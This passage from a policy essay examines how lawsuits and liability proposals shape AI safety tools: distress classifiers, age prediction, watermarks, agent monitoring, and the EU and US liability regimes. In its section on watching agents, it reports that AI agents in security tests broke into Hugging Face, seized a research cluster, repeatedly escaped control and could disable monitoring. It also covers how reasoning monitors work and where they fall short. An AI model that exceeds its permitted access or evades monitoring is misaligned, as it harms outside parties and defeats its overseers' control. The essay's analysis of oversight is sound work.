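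SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, which may make companies more candid with the state but could also leave victims of an AI system unaware of a danger that regulators already know about. Similarly, when the FDA kept millions of medical device reports out of its public database, lawyers could not use them to find cases.

Congress has kept some safety research out of court. In the 1970s, it began paying states to identify dangerous roads, but states feared that their surveys would help injured drivers sue them. Congress later barred the use of those surveys in lawsuits, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). The protection covers material that an agency compiled for the federal programme, but not records that another agency, such as the police, collected for its own purposes.

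A similar ban for AI tests would not be enough to get developers to run them. In the earlier example, suppose that victims win a quarter of the time and can never use the firm's test. If the firm found the flaw, it would expect to pay $2.5 million in damages, which is less than the $3 million repair. It would leave the flaw in place, so it would have no reason to pay for the test. The states ran their surveys because Congress paid for them and made them a condition of the programme.

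Penalising ignorance works better in this example. Wagner proposed that courts presume causation when a manufacturer has not done adequate basic testing. The firm would then expect to pay the full $2 million if it didn't test, so testing would be worth the cost. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could similarly impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate or disclose the harm they cause. If the law also protected results that a developer promptly gives a regulator, it would reward developers both for looking for harm and for reporting it.

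A court would still have to decide which tests were adequate. Toxicologists have standard tests for chemicals, but AI developers may not yet know how to test for a new danger. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability law would fully solve this problem, and wants regulators or independent experts to check what developers investigate before anyone is harmed. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed safety rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but he now writes that they are emerging.

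## Which AI detection tools exist now, and what law stood behind them?

Developers now scan chats for signs of distress, put hidden marks in the pictures their models make, and use AI models to monitor other AI models. Some of these tools appeared within weeks of a lawsuit. Others were in use before any legislature had acted, which limits how far liability can explain why they were built.

### Distress, age and parental alerts

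In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the role-play service Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The same day, the company announced a pop-up that directs users to a crisis line when they type certain phrases about self-harm. It must have built the pop-up before the suit, though it may have known that one was coming. Facebook had already begun running a classifier for suicidal posts in 2017, though no law required it. It left out the European Union, where privacy law made such scanning risky.

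Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, according to Beecher Local's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI* (2025). Their complaint says that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If so, OpenAI already had a working classifier, but its warnings reached nobody who could help him. About a month after the suit, OpenAI introduced parental controls. When the system detects possible acute distress on a teenager's account, trained staff review the case and can alert a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's.

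| Date | Legal event | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies | Character.AI announces its crisis pop-up |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character Technologies | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers, with classifiers on what they write and read |
| August to September 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI; California's legislature passes SB 243 | OpenAI introduces parental controls and distress alerts |
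| October to November 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s and adds age checks |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect | OpenAI begins to predict users' ages |
| June to August 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens |

The timing is consistent with legal pressure, but it doesn't show how much of that pressure came from the Raine lawsuit. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission also demanded information from seven chatbot companies, and Raine's father testified to the Senate. The attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about the deaths while they were deciding whether to let it restructure as a more conventional company. A refusal could have cost OpenAI far more than damages to one family. Later that month, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by what the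 company had done since the lawsuit, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to publish and follow a protocol for preventing suicidal content, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. From July 2027, operators must also report how many crisis referrals they issued. That count will rise if a classifier detects more people in distress or raises more false alarms, and it won't include people the classifier missed.

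In December 2025, Anthropic described a classifier that shows a crisis banner to users of its chatbot, Claude. This is roughly what the statute was about to require. Anthropic bars users under 18 and was not a defendant in the Garcia or Raine cases. OpenAI, a defendant, also built parental alerts and age prediction, which the statute does not require. This difference is consistent with the statute setting a minimum and the lawsuits adding to it, although two companies are too few to show a pattern.

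SB 243 explains age prediction less well, because the law's extra protections for minors, such as break reminders every three hours and limits on sexual content, apply only if the operator knows that a user is a minor. A company worried only about this statute might prefer not to find out. But OpenAI now estimates age from signals such as how old an account is, when its owner uses it and what age the owner has given. It also had a commercial reason to do so. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that age checks would let the company relax its restrictions for adults and allow erotica.

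Few error figures have been published. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's age predictor had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, an error that would give them the adult version. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also said that its updated model responded appropriately in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77%. That score measures the chatbot's replies, not how often the parental alerts miss a teenager in danger.

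Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat, closing a service as Craigslist did after the FOSTA vote. But it could enforce the ban only by finding out which users were under 18, so it needed a better age check even as it stopped looking for distress in teenagers' open-ended chats.

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Eight more states followed on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight complaints mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. They also accuse it of using children's data without proper consent and without taking adequate steps to find out who is a child. This second claim puts more pressure on OpenAI to check ages than SB 243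 does, because it directly faults the company for not knowing which users are children.

The features OpenAI cites in its defence came before the October suits, so those suits cannot have caused them. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the company pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) dates ChatGPT for Teens to August, after Florida's suit but before the others. The states want courts to order further changes.

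Without such an order, a company can respond to a deception claim by changing its advertising instead of its product. Private lawsuits press companies more directly to change the design. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, filed three more in October, alleging product liability and negligence. It expects them to join a group of cases already before a San Francisco court.

### Watermarks and the tools that read them

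In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would develop watermarks or other signs of origin for AI-made sound and pictures. Five weeks later, Google DeepMind released SynthID. For images, SynthID uses one neural network to make changes too small to see and another to detect them, even after someone crops or compresses the picture.

A later version works on text. When a language model chooses among plausible next words, the system uses a secret key to score each word and slightly favours those with higher scores. Software with the key checks whether a passage scores higher than ordinary writing would. Short or heavily edited passages contain too little evidence for this check.

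Google invented its watermark before California's governor signed the AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in September 2024. The Act may help explain why Google later let the public check for the watermark, though it cannot explain the invention itself. Google first offered its detector to selected testers in May 2025, then let anyone check an image in its Gemini app that November. The Act was due to apply from January 2026. An amendment signed in October 2025 delayed it by seven months, but Google had probably done much of the work on the public check by then.

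Article 50 of the EU AI Act also requires marks, but it differs from the California law in what it covers.

| | California's AI Transparency Act | Article 50 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2, 2026 | Since August 2, 2026, with a grace period until December 2 for generators already on the market |
| Which developers | Those whose generator has more than a million monthly users | Those of any size |
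| Material | Images, video and audio | Images, video, audio and text |
| Hidden mark | Required | Required, in a form that machines can detect |
| Free public detector | Required, for the developer's own output | Not expressly required |
| Maximum penalty | $5,000 per violation per day | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

Public authorities enforce both rules. The main test of the California law will be companies that had a detector but kept it from the public. In May 2024, for example, OpenAI gave selected researchers a detector that identified about 98% of images from its own generator, DALL-E 3, and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of human-made images. But it flagged only 5% to 10% of images from other companies' generators.

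California's law allows that limitation, since it requires a developer's detector to recognise only that developer's output. Someone with a suspicious video may have to try one company's tool after another. Negative results from all of them wouldn't prove that the video was real, because a fraudster can use a freely downloadable model that adds no mark or whose marking code is easy to remove.

Marks also have little effect if the sites where people watch videos ignore them. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded a marked AI video to eight social platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the footage was not real, and viewers had to open the description to see this. From January 2027, the amended California law will require large platforms to look for standard marks and tell users what they find. Platforms earned advertising revenue from the videos whether or not they disclosed the marks,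 so if all eight start disclosing them soon after the law takes effect, that would be good evidence that the law caused the change.

Text is an even better test, because OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold its tool back. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had a text watermark that was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT produced enough text. The company had not released it, partly because nearly a third of users surveyed said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. Article 50 removes much of that disadvantage in Europe because it also applies to rivals. California's law doesn't cover text, so if OpenAI marks text for European users but not for Americans, the law will be the most likely reason.

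Schools wanted text detectors long before Article 50 applied. The start-up GPTZero appeared in January 2023, and Turnitin, which sells plagiarism software to schools, added a detector that April. OpenAI released a public classifier in January 2023 but withdrew it six months later. The classifier had caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. In a 2023 test, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. Schools bought these tools to catch cheating, but false alarms mainly harmed students, who had no say in which detector to buy.

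### Watching what agents do

Activity logs for AI agents became available without a law requiring them. In July 2023, LangChain, which makes software for building agents, launched a product that traces each step an agent takes. The EU's logging rules for high-risk AI systems will not apply until December 2027.

Some developers also used models to read these records. In March, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reported that OpenAI was using one of its models to review its coding agents' sessions after they ended. The monitor examined the agents' actions and written reasoning and sent suspicious cases to people.

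OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover those agents. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors ran on most internal coding work and many training runs, but not on the cybersecurity tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI had also left off some of its product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. That explains why it didn't block dangerous actions during the tests, but a monitor that only watched would have interfered much less with the measurement.

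Ordinary network security tools raised alerts on June 27 and July 5, according to OpenAI's technical report. After the first, staff decided that they did not need to stop the test. After the second, they took an affected system offline, made repairs, and resumed the tests on July 7. Another team had seen some of the agents' unauthorised behaviour in late May, but the people leading the July response did not understand its significance.

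Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security tools raised the alert that led the company to the cause on July 19, and it connected the two events the next day. Hugging Face therefore found the harm before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI held the agents' records. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that helped investigate, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts from OpenAI. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

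OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. For its more powerful Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use. Staff receive severe alerts at any hour and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also adding sensors to its research computers and building a way to stop many tests at once.

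California's lawsuit came too late to have caused these changes, because OpenAI announced them on August 26 and California sued on November 16. But the state had already begun to apply pressure. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served the subpoena at the end of September. Fifteen states also demanded information, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office).

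The break-in itself is a simpler explanation. The agents had also gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and the company paused some training while it improved its security. It would have had good reason to watch such tests more closely even if no victim could sue. Liability may do more to explain why, before the break-in, OpenAI had put safeguards on its customer products and monitors on its coding agents, but not on tests that could harm outsiders. Perhaps the company trusted that its test environment was isolated, but expecting to pay for damage to outsiders would have given it another reason to check.

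The lawsuit aims to create that expectation. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. The state wants a court to order changes, return money to those who lost it and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

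Much of California's evidence comes from OpenAI's own detection. OpenAI officials allegedly told Bonta's office that they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites an October disclosure that agents inside the company could disable monitoring. The eight states' complaints also use the company's admissions about Hugging Face as evidence. The threat of a lawsuit did not stop OpenAI from publishing such findings during the investigation. But California alleges that the company answered subpoenas with mostly public material and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

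Regulators may also have trouble learning about models that a company never releases. The model behind most of the break-in was for internal use only, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover it. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. If this difference matters, we would expect developers to monitor internal models more closely for California than for Europe, but a company is unlikely to run two monitoring systems for the same research.

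Other organisations had similar failures that summer. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models reached real systems during security exercises. It also describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. The Institute sells no models, so commercial liability is an unlikely reason for its monitoring. Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that their evidence includes only disclosed incidents. An organisation with no reported incidents may have safer agents or may not have looked.

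In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since published a measure of how well it oversees its agents. It also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic is subject to the same California law as OpenAI, so its publication shows how much developers can choose to disclose beyond what that law requires, although the company may also hope to shape future rules.

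Anthropic's newest kind of monitor came from a technical problem. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model works out without writing it down. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presented a way to translate a model's internal activity into text. One model describes the activity in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The paper came out in May 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and every state lawsuit against OpenAI.

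Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that tools of this kind were forming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but were not yet reliable enough to be its main defence. These tools are becoming more important because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. A court order requiring OpenAI to keep reading written reasoning could therefore preserve a tool that is becoming less useful.

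### Harms that nobody has to look for

The monitors at OpenAI and Anthropic cover models that run on the companies' own computers. They don't cover agents that people run at home on downloaded models, and those users have little reason to search their agents' logs for harm to strangers.

Another gap concerns harms that build up slowly across many users. The state complaints mention damage to critical thinking, but a user whose judgment gets slightly worse has no bill to show a court and cannot compare herself with millions of others. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) points out that users cannot inspect a developer's monitoring or check that a system serves their interests, and proposes that developers have a duty to look for harm across all their users. Such measurement is possible, since OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened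 emotional attachment to ChatGPT. But OpenAI chose what to count, and outsiders cannot repeat the count without access to the chats.

False statements about private people are also hard to find, because each chatbot answer appears on one user's screen. Several companies now sell a service that sends chatbots thousands of questions and tracks their answers about a brand, which businesses buy because a bad answer can lose them sales. A private person could ask a chatbot about herself, but she would not see the answer her employer got yesterday. She cannot sue over that answer unless someone shows it to her, and even then, the Georgia ruling for OpenAI suggests that a warning to users may defeat her claim.

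## What would putting the burden on developers produce?

Developers hold the models, the test results and, for models they run on their own servers, the logs. Many legislators therefore want them to pay for more of the harm their systems cause. The most advanced law of this kind is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It treats software as a product, even if customers only use it over the internet, and treats an AI developer as the manufacturer. A person injured by a defective system can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless.

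The directive covers products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, and EU countries must write it into national law by that date. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company.

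None of the American proposals is law, and any bills still pending will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, combines negligence with strict liability for defective AI products. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes similar rules in Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, which was still a discussion draft in March 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on another draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

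Two more proposals followed the summer's break-ins by AI agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

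The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written two model bills for state legislatures. One extends ordinary product liability to the most capable AI models, and the other imposes strict liability for catastrophes.

| Regime | Status | Standard for developers | Harm covered | Proof and defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Adopted; covers products marketed from December 9, 2026 | Strict liability for defective products | Death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to personal property or data | Courts can order disclosure and presume a defect; the developer usually escapes if nobody could have discovered the defect |
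| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in 2025 | Negligence, and strict liability for defective products | Physical, psychological, financial and reputational harm; property damage | Victims who blame the design must usually prove that a reasonable alternative existed |
| Blackburn draft | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Negligence, and strict liability | Much the same as the AI LEAD Act | No need to prove an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable" |
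| Hawley–Murphy bill | Introduced by October 1, 2026 | Recklessness | Hacking by AI agents | Victims must show reckless design |
| Institute's product bill | Model bill, July 2026 | A state's existing product liability law | Harm from a defective frontier model | Missing records can count against the developer |
| Institute's catastrophe bill | Model bill, July 2026 | Strict liability, with no need for a defect | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion of property damage, or major disruption of critical infrastructure | Victims must prove only that the model caused the harm |

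The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that it would work better than new rules. Eastland reports that legal experts doubt it is strong enough, since few precedents settle how careful a developer must be or who pays for the harm a rogue agent causes. So for now, American developers are mostly subject to negligence law, and it is uncertain whether product liability also applies.

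The type of harm a law covers can matter as much as its standard. The directive excludes purely financial losses, so the stranger whose savings the furniture shop's agent took would probably get nothing under it. The AI LEAD Act does cover financial injury. The directive also compensates only people, not companies, so Hugging Face could not use it.

### What negligence rewards

Under negligence law, a developer mainly needs to show that it did what careful developers do. A federal duty of care would therefore push developers to use the same central classifiers and recognised tests, and to keep records proving it. Anaesthesia is the closest precedent. Once Harvard's hospitals had written down minimum standards for monitoring patients, a hospital without an oximeter would have struggled to defend itself. Developers would pay for the tools and pass some of the cost on to customers. The cost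 should be modest, since most large developers already run something similar.

These tools would miss any hazard that the common set of tests leaves out. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover its cybersecurity tests. If no other developer monitored such tests either, a court might have found the omission reasonable.

California already requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, so anyone can compare their methods before and after a duty of care takes effect. If the methods are no more alike two years later, or if most new spending goes to techniques that no competitor uses, the prediction that they will converge is wrong. Convergence alone would be weaker evidence, because developers also copy each other for technical reasons.

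The Hawley–Murphy bill would probably do less. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so the best evidence of it is an alert that somebody saw and dismissed. OpenAI's staff decided after the first alert in June that they did not need to stop the test. If the bill had been law, the company would have wanted a better procedure for answering alerts and a written reason for each one it dismissed. It would have had less reason to install new monitors, since those produce more alerts.

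Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators expect liability to give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents. If developers responded to the bill by monitoring activities that nobody had watched before, the senators would be right and the prediction made here would be wrong. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, said that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human defendants, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers instead.

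### Product liability and the value of a log

A product liability claim depends on whether the product was defective, which victims can rarely prove without access to the developer's evidence. Under the directive, a victim first presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds and to compile it in a form she can understand. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product lacks a logging function that EU or national law requires.

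A developer that never recorded a conversation has nothing to disclose, so the disclosure rule alone might encourage it to record less. But courts can also presume a defect, a causal link or both in technically complex cases, even if the developer has disclosed everything. The victim then only has to show that the defect or the link is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can contest the presumption, but it needs evidence of what the system did.

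For example, suppose 100 people each claim €100,000 from a developer, and its system was to blame in 40 cases. With complete logs, the courts get every case right and the developer pays €4 million. Without logs, if claimants have to prove everything and only 10 succeed, the developer pays €1 million, so keeping logs costs it €3 million. If the presumption instead helps 70 of them win without logs, the developer pays €7 million, so keeping logs saves it €3 million. Storage costs aside, the developer saves money by keeping logs when more claimants would win without them than have valid claims.

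The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would give developers a more direct reason to keep logs. It would require them to keep logs of model behaviour, test results and incident reports for at least six years after release, and let a court assume that anything missing would have hurt the developer's case. A court deciding whether a model is defective would also consider how the developer monitored its use, whether testers were independent enough, and whether the developer tested again after each major change.

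Product liability should therefore lead developers to keep searchable logs for years and to test for longer before release. Carmakers are the precedent for keeping logs. They already had data from airbag sensors, and lawsuits gave them a reason to keep it, as General Motors found in the *Bachman* case. The precedent for longer testing is weaker. Medical device companies that faced lawsuits did more safety research and introduced fewer new products, but they may have delayed products because they feared admitting a fault.

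The directive also gives developers a reason to keep testing after release. A developer can avoid liability by proving that even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, but it must prove this for the whole period in which it can still update the product. For a chatbot on the developer's servers, that period lasts as long as the chatbot runs. The developer's own ignorance is not a defence, and a warning does not excuse a product that is otherwise defective. Countries that already exclude the defence for undiscoverable defects may continue to do so, as Finland will, but new exclusions can cover only specific types of product.

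The developer would pay for storage and testing, and customers would wait longer for new models. The logs would still miss harms that nobody complains about, and European victims would get no help with discrimination or purely financial losses. A log can also show what an agent did without showing why. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators that developers should have to preserve agents' written reasoning too.

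Europe will soon provide a test of the prediction about liability. The AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027, a year after the directive does, and probably won't cover most consumer chatbots. If developers start keeping chatbot logs for longer in 2027, the directive is a likely cause. If logging changes only for high-risk systems, and only as the AI Act's deadline approaches, the prediction is wrong. Some developers have offered business customers contracts under which they store none of the customers' prompts, and more such contracts in Europe would also count against the prediction.

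For testing, the relevant measure is the time between a developer's first finished version of a model and its public release. If that time keeps shrinking under the new rules, liability has not led to longer testing, though automated tests might let a developer do more in less time.

A government could also order companies to keep records. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* describes a proposal that would make companies report certain incidents and preserve the model's weights and activity data for investigators. Unlike the directive, such an order would work even if no victim sued.

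### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make frontier AI developers strictly liable for catastrophes, much as companies that blast with dynamite are for the damage they cause. Victims would not have to prove that the model was defective or its developer careless. The bill covers developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and that control a model capable of catastrophic harm. A company that has never carried out a training run that large would not be covered, even if its model were equally dangerous.

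Under this bill, a developer benefits from keeping dangerous customers away from its models, but not from matching its competitors' precautions. The bill should therefore lead to stricter identity checks, classifiers aimed at biological and cyber weapons, and tools that trace misuse across accounts. OpenAI needed such a tracing tool in Canada, where it failed to notice that a banned user had opened a second account.

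This prediction rests on the British refund rule. Once receiving banks had to pay half of each refund regardless of fault, many became stricter about who could open an account and bought services that trace money mules. The comparison has a serious weakness, because British banks saw about 35,000 scam payments a month, whereas a developer might go ten years without a claim under the catastrophe bill. The developer's managers would have to act on estimates of a disaster that had never happened, so I expect a slower response.

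The developer would pay for these checks first, then pass the expense on to customers through higher prices. The bill voids contracts that make anyone else cover the developer's liability, but it doesn't control what the developer charges. The checks would also burden legitimate biologists and security researchers, who ask many of the same questions as criminals.

The checks would miss anyone with a clean record or a stolen identity. The bill would also create no liability for a model that contributed to 99 deaths in a year without meeting any of the other thresholds, although victims could still sue under other laws. The bill exempts deployers, so it gives a hospital or a shop no new reason to monitor its own AI agents.

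The prediction fails if developers covered by such a law reject no more customers than before. It also fails if smaller developers outside the law tighten their checks just as much, because something other than the law must then be the cause.

Victims would still have to show which model caused the harm. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that secrecy at AI laboratories makes it hard to establish liability, and propose safety documentation modelled partly on nuclear energy and aviation. The catastrophe bill does not require such documentation. A developer would therefore want to trace misuse privately, in time to stop it, but would have little reason to help outsiders trace a disaster back to its model.

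### More damage than a developer can pay

The catastrophe bill applies to the losses that are most likely to exceed what a developer can pay, and it doesn't require insurance. It makes every frontier developer that contributed to the model liable for the whole loss, which helps only if one of them can pay. Under the AI LEAD Act, the deployer can be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Deployers would have a reason to check a developer's finances and insurance before buying, much as suppliers of implant materials demanded proof of insurance from their customers.

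Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, which would make developers pay for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident happens. Neither the AI LEAD Act nor the institute's two bills include this idea.

The developer in the earlier example can pay at most $100 million and has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion disaster. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but its expected liability is only $1 million. If near misses are ten times as common as disasters, it has a 10% chance of one each year, and punitive damages of $90 million for each near miss would raise its expected liability by $9 million, to match the expected harm. If the $2 million classifier prevents 60% of both near misses and disasters, it would then cut the developer's expected liability by $6 million a year, so the developer would buy it.

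If near misses are only twice as common as disasters, the award would have to be $450 million. The developer can still pay only $100 million, so the classifier saves it $1.8 million, too little to justify buying it. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil accepts this limit. He calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with 10 near misses, only 10 times that loss. A capable system that behaved well until it had the chance to do great damage might produce no near misses.

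Even if near misses are frequent, developers may build the wrong tools. Weil concedes that the cheapest way to prevent small accidents might do little to prevent catastrophes, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. In the example, a classifier that stopped only near misses would save the developer $5.4 million a year and leave the risk of disaster unchanged.

American courts would also resist awarding such punitive damages. They usually require proof of malice or recklessness, though a legislature could change that requirement. But the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages to be ten or more times the compensation. In Weil's clinical trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation.

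Juries would also have to estimate the probability of something that did not happen. In the same example, lowering the estimated chance of catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.02% would cut the total award from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such estimates, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is a fair answer to anyone who prefers regulation, but a regulator can revise a bad estimate, whereas overpaying by $2 billion may put a company out of business.

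### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer screen users, read logs or withdraw the model, so it has to find problems before release. The maker of the RotaShield vaccine, by contrast, could stop selling it when reports of harm arrived.

The catastrophe bill would make developers strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of such a release, including those caused by modified versions. Under the institute's product bill, a developer could not blame a modification it should have known the release would allow. Both bills should lead developers to test how easily outsiders can remove a model's safeguards. A cautious developer might also run the model on its own servers for several months and study how it is misused before deciding whether to publish the weights. This prediction is wrong if covered developers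 keep publishing weights as soon as a model is ready.

The European directive puts less pressure on these developers. It excludes free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the defects, so that company would have to do the testing even though it did not train the model. Developers that publish weights to attract paying customers may not qualify for the exclusion, and courts will have to decide where commercial activity begins.

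Victims may also struggle to identify which published model a criminal used, which weakens the incentive under any of these laws. A court also could not easily enforce a judgment against a developer with no assets in the country. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name an American agent who can receive lawsuits, but that does not guarantee that anyone pays. Weil adds that liability cannot cover some indirect harms. If one company's published model helps its competitors catch up, and one of them then rushes out a dangerous product, nobody could plausibly sue the first company.

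### Keeping everyone's conversations

The tools that protect a developer in court involve reading and storing what its users write. Claims under the directive can arise up to 10 years after a product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A developer that wanted to prepare for every claim would have to keep an enormous archive of users' conversations, including ones about illness, work and family.

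The directive leaves EU data protection law in place, which generally forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than they need it. It also doesn't compensate people for privacy violations. Having records would therefore help a developer under the directive, but keeping them could bring penalties under data protection law. The developer would probably keep technical data, such as model versions and the actions an agent took, for much longer than the text of conversations. Those records would be more useful in a dispute over a payment an agent made than in a case about what a chatbot said to a depressed teenager.

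Developers in the United States would have a stronger incentive to store user data, because the country has no general federal privacy law. A leaked archive could still lead to lawsuits, and some users would move to models that run on their own computers, where no developer can detect anything. If American developers shortened their retention periods after a product liability law took effect, that would show that privacy mattered more to them than evidence.

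### Uses that don't pay for their risk

Developers can also avoid liability by refusing to serve risky customers, as DuPont did with implant makers. Suppose a developer earns $50,000 a year from a small clinic that uses its model to help diagnose rare diseases. The clinic's patients gain $500,000 in better health, but the developer expects to pay $80,000 for the model's mistakes. Unless the clinic can pay at least $30,000 more, the developer cancels the contract, even though the patients gain far more than the mistakes cost.

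Weil argues that strict liability slows AI down only when the risks begin to rival the benefits, because customers who benefit will accept higher prices. That works if the clinic can charge its patients or their insurers for the improvement. If it can't, he would subsidise the useful activity directly rather than let developers leave victims uncompensated. But a legislature that passes a liability law may not pass the subsidy.

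Developers would probably withdraw most often from uses where revenue is low and a single mistake is expensive, such as free medical advice or access for small laboratories. They would keep large contracts but monitor them more. Developers publish lists of forbidden uses, so outsiders could track new bans. If the new bans fell equally on profitable and unprofitable uses, liability would be a poor explanation for them. Weil also warns that developers might move to countries with weaker laws. They would still be liable for injuries in countries with stricter laws, but victims there might be unable to collect damages.

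## What would putting the burden on deployers produce?

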